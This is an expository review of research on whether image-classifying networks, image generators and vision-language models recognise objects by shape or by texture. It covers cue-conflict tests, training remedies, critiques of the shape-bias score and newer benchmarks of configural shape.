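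They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues had developed to repaint photographs in the manner of an artist. The method feeds both pictures to a CNN. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in some layer. These responses record what is where in the picture. The sums

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

record only which filters tend to respond together, because adding over all positions discards the layout. To put elephant skin on a cat, a program adjusts the pixels of a new image $x$ until its $F$ is close to the cat's and its $G$ is close to the skin's. In simplified form, it minimizes

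$$a\,\lVert F(x)-F(\text{cat})\rVert^2+b\,\lVert G(x)-G(\text{skin})\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how much each picture counts. This fits the researchers' definition of texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere. By shape they meant all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

There were 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200.

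Ten people saw each image briefly, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories. The noise limited further processing in the brain, which made for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. The instructions were to give an impression of the image, and they did not mention shape or texture.

If $N_{\text{shape}}$ answers match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ match the texture, then

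$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the shape category for 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 720 and some third category for 240. Its shape bias is $240/960=25\%$. Another model gives 90 shape answers, 30 texture answers and 1,080 others. Its shape bias is 75%, although it recognized far fewer shapes than the first. Because the formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, it measures a model's preference between shape and texture but doesn't measure how well the model recognizes either. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

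People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a 50-layer CNN from 2015) and 17.2% for VGG-16. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the test with different instructions. People told to go by shape answered almost exactly as before, so they seem to use shape by default. People told to go by texture still often answered by shape, and their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

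### Silhouettes filled with the wrong texture

A second group reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with a texture from something else, such as golf-ball dimples on a teapot or zebra stripes on a camel. In pilot tests, people readily named all the shapes. The network VGG-19 identified the shape in only 5 of the 40 images. On average, the correct shape came 209th in its ranking of 1,000 categories.

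It also did poorly on texture, naming it for only 4 images. The formula above would give it a shape bias of $5/9$, or 56%, but that figure would rest on nine images and leave out 31 failures. Geirhos and colleagues also used filled silhouettes as a control, and they too found a weaker preference for texture than with style transfer. The size of the texture bias evidently depends on how the images are made, but the gap between people and networks appeared with both methods.

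Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the network gave to the two cues. It gave a higher probability to the shape than to the texture in 14 of 20 cases for man-made objects, but in only 3 for animals, so it made some use of shape. In further experiments, the researchers disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local features of their contours. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the contours locally and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had access to relations between nearby edges but not to the shape of the whole object.

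This problem is somewhat different from relying on texture, because a network could rely more on outlines than on fur and still fail to put the pieces of an outline together. But both findings suggest that these networks had learned something other than what lets people recognize a rabbit in a drawing.

### Why the networks preferred texture

CNNs may rely on texture because their small filters can respond to a patch of fur but not to a whole rabbit. Most ImageNet photographs can be classified from small patches alone. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks called BagNets, which never combine information across more than a small patch. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers for 70% of photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

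That shows texture is enough for ImageNet, but CNNs may still be able to learn shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested this by training some networks to name the shape and others to name the texture in images where the two conflicted. In one set, each image was a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. Networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letters faster and from fewer examples. Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias came mainly from training on ImageNet.

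The design still matters somewhat. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, barely changed the shape bias of a ResNet-50 (20% against 23%), but the attention covered only small neighborhoods. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a much higher shape bias for a CNN with very large filters than for a similar one with three-by-three filters. The distance over which a layer can combine information therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses convolution or attention. Modeling networks on the primate visual system did not help much. Three such networks had shape biases of 15%, 20% and 37%.

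Random cropping, a routine step in training, had a larger effect. To get more variety from a fixed set of photographs, engineers cut a random piece out of each one, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A small piece of a rabbit photograph may contain plenty of fur and no complete outline, but it is still labeled "rabbit". When Hermann and colleagues always used the center of the photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried, including from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

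They also blurred the training photographs, distorted their colors and added noise. They reasoned that people see things in fog, dusk and lamplight, while most photographs in the standard collections are well lit. The effects added up, as these results for ResNet-50 show. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
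|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

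The final network gave more than three times as many shape answers as the first, so its higher score is not just the result of losing the texture. But it lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, because texture is useful evidence on ImageNet, especially for telling apart dog breeds with similar shapes.

The training objective, meaning the task a network is trained to do, could also be responsible. Naming a thousand categories might reward attention to texture in a way that other tasks do not. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell how far a photograph had been rotated, a task in which textures that look the same at every angle are no help. Shape bias rose from 30% to 47% in AlexNet and from 22% to 32% in ResNet-50. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, reached 37%, but an ordinary labeled network given the same altered photographs reached 40%, so SimCLR's gain came from the alterations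 rather than from learning without labels.

A network can favor texture and still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and trained a linear readout on its last convolutional layer. The readout identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 66% (chance was about 6%). The shape readout became less accurate in the later layers, which turn the representation into an answer. Baker and colleagues had warned that other cues might outweigh information about shape in a network's decisions.

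### Repainted photographs

The most direct remedy is to make texture useless during training. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. One rabbit might have the brushwork of a seascape and the next flat blocks of color, but both kept the label "rabbit", which only their shape still predicted. The researchers used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one behind the test images, so that a network could not do well just by learning one method's quirks.

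Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, without any change to its design. On these images, the BagNet with tiny patches, which had done well on ImageNet, had the right answer among its top five guesses only 10% of the time, against 79% for ResNet-50. This suggests that the repainting forced networks to combine information across the picture.

The features learned from repainted pictures also transferred better. A network trained only on photographs had the right answer in its top five for 16% of repainted pictures, while one trained only on repainted pictures did so for 83% of photographs. The second network also handled most kinds of distortion better than the first, with blur as the exception. These results don't show whether such training helps with drawings.

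Geirhos and colleagues took all this as evidence that a higher shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, and put the claim in their title. Later evidence supports that claim less well than it supports the texture bias itself. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared many networks trained on ImageNet and found that accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell steadily as shape bias rose. Shape bias also didn't explain how well networks handled corrupted images. Repainting changes the training in more than one way, and the gains in robustness may come from the variety it adds.

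Jo and Bengio's doubt about networks trained on altered photographs also applies to the 81% figure. Training on repainted pictures gives a network over a million examples in which texture doesn't predict what the object is. Children learn to go by shape even though texture usually is a good guide in the world around them.

### Larger models and image generators

Later models scored higher on shape bias without training on repainted images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, the largest vision transformer of its time. After final training on ImageNet, one version had a shape bias of 87%, when most vision models were at 20 to 30%. ViT-22B had also learned from about four billion images, so it is hard to tell how much of the high score came from its size and how much from its training data.

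Image generators went further. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used programs that make pictures from text to classify pictures instead. Two of the three, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a test image $x$, one adds noise to it and has the model restore it once for each category $k$, guided by the text "A bad photo of a cat", "A bad photo of a clock" and so on. The category whose restored image is closest to the original wins:

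$$\hat{k}=\arg\min_k\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde{x}(x_t,k)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise at level $t$, $\tilde{x}(x_t,k)$ is the restored version, and $w_t$ gives more weight to some noise levels than to others. The average is over many levels and samples of noise. The method is far too slow for practical use because the model must go through every category for each picture.

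Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti, a different type of generator, 92%. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models rely on shape because they are trained with noise. Noise hides fine detail first, and most texture is fine detail, so a model that learns to restore noisy pictures has to rely on their coarse structure. When ResNet-50 was trained with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and with noise during both training and testing it rose to 78%. But Parti is not a diffusion model and scored almost as high as Stable Diffusion, so noise can't be the full explanation. Generating a picture may also require more knowledge of shape than labeling one. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) supports this with networks trained on a mixture of the two tasks, which relied more on shape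 when generation had more weight.

Models with a human-level shape bias still differed from people in the errors they made. Over 17 sets of altered images, Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model tested but well below the agreement between two people. The ResNet-50 trained and tested with noise scored 0.18, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50 at 0.21, although its shape bias was nearly four times as high.

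The score can also depend on how researchers describe the categories to the model. The same CLIP model had a shape bias of 80% when Jaini and colleagues used a single phrase for each category and 57% when they combined 80 phrases, though the 80 phrases made it more accurate overall.

### Vision-language models and the prompt

One can ask a VLM to go by shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues first asked VLMs a neutral question, "Which option best describes the image?", with the 16 categories as options. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. GPT-4V scored 48%, but it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average shape bias hardly changed.

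Many of these VLMs use a CLIP encoder with a shape bias of about 60%, and their own shape bias only roughly matches it. Attaching the language model changed the score by between −9.5 and +7.4 points, which implies that the encoder passes on information about both shape and texture. The language model then selects one of them. In the models whose probabilities the researchers could read, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. In one LLaVA model, the shape and the texture were the top two answers for only 18% of images, far fewer than if the model had split its probability between the two, for example between cat and elephant.

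Prompts changed the shape bias, but only within limits. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, and also had a language model search for wordings that worked better. In InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% with almost no change in accuracy. With a neutral question it was 68%, so the prompts mostly shifted it toward texture. People's shape bias also falls when they try to go by texture and hardly changes when they try to go by shape, but it starts from a much higher level.

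These VLMs date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how a model of late 2026 would behave. Research on newer VLMs has moved to other conflicts between cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tests several, including a conflict between the coarse structure of one image and the fine detail of another, which resembles the one between shape and texture. People went by the coarse structure 80% of the time, an InternVL3.5 model 60%, and two Gemma 4 models 42% and 44%. There was no conflict in which all the models favored the opposite cue from people, but every model differed substantially from people on at least one.

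Papers from 2026 still report a texture bias in networks that only classify images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders favored texture on a small set of cue-conflict images, and encoders trained with guidance from language moved toward shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that an ordinary network went by texture, and that training with help from event cameras produced a similar shift toward shape. These cameras register changes in brightness, so they respond mainly to moving edges. Researchers have found many ways to shift the preference since 2018, but the usual training method still produces a preference for texture.

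### Training on the vision of infants

Infants have blurred sight, miss faint differences in brightness, and see little color, while a network is trained on sharp, colorful photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* whether this difference helps explain why people go by shape.

Researchers compiled decades of measurements of how sight develops from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each of three abilities. The network's simulated age rises during training, and each photograph passes through filters that match its current age. All three abilities improve from the start, each at its own pace.

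The first filter is blur, for visual acuity. An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600. For an image $w$ pixels wide and an acuity $x$, the width of the blur in pixels is

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}.$$

In a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, enough to hide the texture of fur. Normal acuity gives a blur of 0.3 pixels, which is hardly visible.

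Color is simpler. The filter mixes the photograph with a gray copy of itself, starting from all gray and ending with full color.

The third filter imitates contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. Any picture can be broken down into waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine, some strong and some weak. At age $t$ in months, the filter deletes every wave whose power is below

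$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strict the filter is at birth and how fast it relaxes. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold drops to zero and the whole picture gets through.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 this way on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. They report three versions of the new training, which differ in how long and how severe the early limits are. The strictest reached a shape bias of 90%. A balanced version reached 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The mildest reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0%. Children aged four to six have a shape bias of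 88% on such images. The shape-bias scores from Lu and colleagues are medians over the 16 categories, so small differences from other studies mean little.

The balanced network already had a strong shape bias at a simulated age of about 20 months, while the ordinary one favored texture throughout training. The new training also raised the shape bias of eight other networks, including vision transformers, and of networks that learned without labels.

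In one control, the network trained on the same levels of blur, contrast and color in random order. It gave fewer shape answers than the network that trained on them in order of age, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. So the order helps, beyond the variety that the filters add to the photographs.

In the other control, Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three filters. The contrast filter had the largest effect. Alone, it produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for all three together in this experiment. Blur alone produced 41%, and blur with color 44%. This was a surprise, because earlier attempts to imitate infant sight had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong waves carry most of an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mainly texture. Blur removes only the fine waves, but the contrast filter removes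 weak ones whether they are fine or broad. Each combination was trained only once, but the gap of about 30 points between contrast and blur is unlikely to be due to chance.

The study is better evidence about networks than about infants. Measurements of children determine the shape of each curve, but not how severe the contrast filter should be or how many months each round of training should represent. Lu and colleagues tried a range of settings and chose the strictest version for its high shape bias. The results held when they used the same settings on two larger sets of photographs. They also say that their filters don't faithfully reproduce what an infant sees.

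Their claim that the model relies on shape more than any yet reported is true only if we exclude the image generators, which score 92% to 99%. The more impressive result is that an ordinary network, given the new training on the usual number of photographs, relied on shape more than VLMs that had learned from vastly more.

Lu and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which the layout of a natural scene forms the shape of something else, such as a teapot made of clouds. People see these shapes without effort. The ordinary ResNet-50 named 9% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21%. The network given the strictest version of the new training named only 36%, even though it goes by shape about as often as a child does.

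## Does the shape-bias test measure what it claims to?

Using images of teapots made of clouds, Lu and colleagues found that a model can have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognizing shapes. Critics have questioned nearly every part of the test, including the cue-conflict images, the answer buttons and the formula for the score.

### Texture sources that contain shapes

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test images don't separate shape from texture. Style transfer copies color as well as texture, and if the texture source is a picture of objects, it copies pieces of those objects too. In one image, a boat has the "texture" of chairs. A network that labels this image "chair" may have recognized part of a chair by its shape.

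Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how well cue-conflict images separate shape from texture. They compared networks' accuracy at recognizing each category's shape in these images with their accuracy on the same category in silhouettes and edge drawings. If cue-conflict images convey shape properly, categories that are easy to recognize in one kind of image should be easy in the others. Accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the images seem to convey local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained shape information.

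Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures, so people often disagreed about what the texture was. This weakens the human result, because someone who can't tell what a texture is will answer by shape even without preferring shape. The difficulty of identifying textures might also explain why people still mostly went by shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to go by texture.

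The objection is weaker for animals, because their texture sources were patches of skin or fur. A patch of elephant skin shows no trunk or ears, but ResNet-50 still classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The mixed images were also a compromise. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, CNNs may fail on purer images such as sketches simply because those images look so unlike photographs.

### Texture in the background

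Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. Burgert and colleagues argue that this is unfair to CNNs, which add up evidence from every part of an image.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose substantially on a version of the score that also accounts for accuracy. Ordinary networks gained about as much from the cleaner background as they would have from training on repainted photographs.

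But people saw the textured backgrounds too, and they still answered by shape. The backgrounds therefore explain part of the networks' low scores, but not why people differ from the networks. People can presumably pick out the object and ignore what surrounds it, which is a real difference from how the networks process the picture.

### Silhouettes on the answer buttons

In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories. Burgert and colleagues suspect that these icons encouraged people to match shapes, especially when they were unsure which cue to use, but they did not measure this effect. The icons and the hard-to-read textures may have raised the human score somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap between ResNet-50's 22% and people's 96%.

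### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection is that when two cues conflict, a viewer may follow one because it is more conspicuous, even if the viewer normally depends on the other. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

The experiment used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the whole object but leaves large parts intact, and a 6-by-6 grid breaks up the parts as well. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. To remove color, they converted the photographs to grayscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of words, or pressed a separate button if they couldn't make out the picture.

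The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
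| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the photographs in more varied ways, removed much of this weakness without changing the network's design. CLIP came closest to people in every column.

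The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network's performance might drop more under the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that modern training may include similar alterations.

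Removing one cue also reveals little about whether viewers use it if they can rely on others. Someone who can recognize a rabbit by either its fur or its ears will lose almost no accuracy when only the fur is removed. People kept 97% of their accuracy after the coarser shuffle, so they didn't need the arrangement of parts to choose among 16 categories when large pieces of the animal were still visible. They may still use that arrangement when it is available.

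The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both were tested on the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. The data show that this network depends on texture much more than people do, although the paper's title denies a texture bias.

The same study gives good reason to doubt that any such preference is inherent in CNNs. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. The networks trained on medical images depended more on color, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Texture is more useful than shape for recognizing something like a wheat field, which has no characteristic outline.

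### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so a model can score high even if it recognizes little. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same 80% score as a model with 80% shape accuracy and 20% texture accuracy. A model's shape bias can even rise because the model has become worse at recognizing textures.

When ImageNet CNNs could choose any of their 1,000 labels, they gave the shape label for an average of about 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture label for about 21%. For about three quarters of the images, their answer matched neither cue. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice to the test's own categories, the figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not on the list. The restricted test records "cat" and credits the network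 with recognizing a cat, even though its top answer was "rabbit".

The averages imply that restricting the labels also raises the apparent shape bias, from about 16% to 40%. The restriction is defensible because people also had to choose from 16 categories, and letting only the network answer "dishrag" would be unfair in a different way. But a preference based on a quarter of the images is weak evidence of how a network recognizes things in general.

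### Cleaner cues and a ranking measure

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 images in 20 categories chosen based on people's judgments. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers define texture as a pattern that repeats, so that even a small patch is recognizable, and shape as structure that doesn't repeat, both in the outline and inside it. They isolated the cues and inspected each image by hand. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures.

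To score a model, they look at how high the correct label comes in its ranking of all 1,000 labels. If the correct label for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the model's sensitivity to a cue over $N$ images is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

If the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is $(1+0.5+0.01)/3\approx0.50$. Accuracy would treat second place and hundredth place alike. The researchers compute $S_{\text{shape}}$ and $S_{\text{texture}}$ separately, and define the preference for shape as

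$$\frac{S_{\text{shape}}}{S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}}}.$$

On this test, the standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference. Its score for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The two tests also give conflicting results about which kinds of training make a network rely on shape. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist pixel changes too small for people to notice, raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images more than methods designed to raise it. On REFINED-BIAS, it produced no significant change in preference and didn't make networks more sensitive to either cue. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they damaged a network by storing its internal numbers less and less precisely. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images rose while its accuracy on photographs fell. On REFINED-BIAS, its sensitivity to both cues fell, as one would expect.

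The new measure also helps address the dispute over whether shape bias improves accuracy. With cue-conflict images, the answer depends on the networks compared. Among ResNet-50s with different training, those that preferred texture were more accurate, but among networks of different designs with the same training, those that preferred shape were. With the new measure, accuracy rose with sensitivity to both cues and with preference for shape. Six larger models trained with captions (OpenCLIP) or without labels (DINOv2) all preferred shape.

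REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses of its own. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, so that agreement is not independent evidence that the test works. It also uses clocks to test shape and strawberries to test texture, so a network that happens to recognize strawberries better will seem biased toward texture. The test usefully measures what a model can do with each cue alone, but it no longer measures which cue the model relies on when the two conflict.

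### Local contours and whole shapes

Even a perfect test of whether a model relies on shape or texture would not show what kind of shape it uses. A rabbit has local contours, such as the curve at the tip of an ear, and a configural shape, the arrangement of its ears, head, body and tail. A network could recognize a rabbit from the tip of the ear alone, and the test would still count the answer as based on shape.

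Baker and colleagues had already concluded from their scrambled objects that CNNs use local contours but not overall shape. A network can still do fairly well on silhouettes, because an outline contains a lot of local detail. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites an earlier study by Jonas Kubilius and colleagues in which CNNs named about 40% of silhouettes correctly.

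In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested configural shape with "Frankenstein" silhouettes. They cut an animal's silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the two. A bear treated this way still has a bear's head and paws, but the whole is no longer a possible bear. The data, published in Baker (2022), *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, cover whole, fragmented and Frankenstein versions. The Frankenstein versions were harder than the whole animals for people but not for the networks. YFile, the news site of Elder's university, reported that deep networks lack the configural shape perception that people use.

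Doshi and colleagues point out that the method has limits. Flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Insensitivity to a disruption is also indirect evidence that a network can't use the arrangement, because it shows only that the network didn't need it to name the animal.

### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that can be solved only by using the arrangement of a picture's parts. Each of their visual anagrams is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in the other an elephant.

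A diffusion model made the pictures by starting with noise and removing a little at a time. At each step, it estimated the noise twice, once for a wolf in the current image $z$, and once for an elephant in the same image with its squares rearranged. If $\Pi$ stands for the rearrangement and $\Pi^{-1}$ for undoing it, the combined estimate was

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z)+\Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi z).$$

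Removing this noise pushes the image toward a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Every picture was in the same style, simple black paint on a gray background, so that texture would give no clue.

The 72 pairs cover nine animals. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. A model that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and score 0%, while random guessing would score about 1%. Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a model loses sensitivity to texture.

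The standard ResNet-50 scored 17%, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labeled ImageNet photographs scored 24%. SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, scored 78% with a ViT of the same size, though the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75% for SigLIP and 76% for the ViT trained on labels). A DINOv2 model, trained without labels or captions, scored 61%. The best models approached the score of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. The 2018 conclusion that networks don't represent global shape therefore no longer holds for vision models in general.

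Because a model has to get both pictures right, the score makes weak models look weaker than they are. If the two results were independent, a score of 24% would mean naming about half of the individual pictures correctly, and 78% would mean naming about 88%. Doshi and colleagues note that models with low scores could often name single pictures from the set, so the unusual painted style doesn't explain their low scores.

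A model might also score well by using only the seams, where neighboring pieces meet and form new local patterns. BagNets, which can't combine information across more than a small patch, could do this, but they scored between 1% and 6%. Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 models again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

Shape bias and the configural score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted photographs, adversarial training and a method that keeps only a layer's strongest responses all raised shape bias substantially, but none raised the configural score much. The configural score also predicted other abilities better, such as coping with noise (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and relying on the object instead of its background (0.76 against 0.32).

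### Blocking the exchange between patches

In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information through attention, and researchers can block part of that exchange to see what the model needs. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps, or only from patches farther away.

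DINOv2's configural score fell sharply when only nearby patches could exchange information, especially if the restriction was applied in a middle layer, but hardly changed when only distant patches could. The ViT that had scored 24% depended less on distant patches. DINOv2 therefore seems to use its middle layers to work out how the parts of a picture are arranged, by relating distant patches.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the mechanism and saw the ability disappear. But the two conditions don't remove equal amounts of information. A patch has only 12 neighbors within two steps, and more than 200 patches lie beyond them. Some of the damage may come from how much of the picture was cut off, rather than how far away it was.

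Comparing representations, without blocking anything, gave a result consistent with this. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar representations than two pictures of the same animal. This began to reverse after the midpoint, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than the animal throughout.

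Doshi and colleagues credit the training objective. DINOv2, for example, learns to give a small crop of a photograph the same representation as a larger view, which rewards relating parts to wholes. Training on captions may have a similar effect, because captions describe the whole scene. But the models also differ in their training images, so the comparison can't establish that the objective is responsible. Position encoding matters too. ViTs trained with ordinary labels scored about 51% when they used rotary position encoding, which represents where patches are relative to each other, instead of a learned code for each position. *When Models See Wholes*, a later conference abstract, is therefore too broad in claiming that supervised ViTs "fail" the test.

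### Current vision-language models

Anagrams still provide clean, detailed pieces. Results are worse when a viewer has to assemble an object from fragments that mean nothing on their own. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, people identified 20% to 80% of objects in highly fragmented outlines, depending on how much was missing. Most of the networks scored barely above chance.

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 VLMs on similar problems. The models averaged 19% over 12 tasks, and the best reached 30%, compared with 66% for people. These totals are weak evidence about object shape, because many of the tasks involve reading, such as making out Chinese idioms fused into a single character or sentences in mirror writing. Three tasks involve recognizing animals.

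| Task | VLMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs reduced to sparse black-and-white contours | 54–88% | 71% |
| Animals drawn with typed characters | 0–47% | 69% |
| Animals hidden in the layout of another scene | 1–5% | 80% |

The VLMs did well on the sparse contours, and six of them scored higher on these than on ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues kept only the 306 of 800 contour images that passed a human check for recognizability and quality, which makes the comparison somewhat favorable to the VLMs. Even so, the VLMs could not have done this well if they needed fur to recognize an animal.

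GPT-4o recognized 47% of the animals made of typed characters, while the newer GPT-5.5 recognized 1% and Gemini-3.5-Flash recognized none. One model mistook a cow for a portrait of a person. Every model failed on the hidden animals. The models usually described the surrounding scene accurately, so they recognized one interpretation of the picture but missed the second. Pu and colleagues are inconsistent about how much help the models had. They write in one place in the main text that there were no task-specific hints, but their appendix lists prompts that explain how each kind of image was made, including advice to look at the overall shape.

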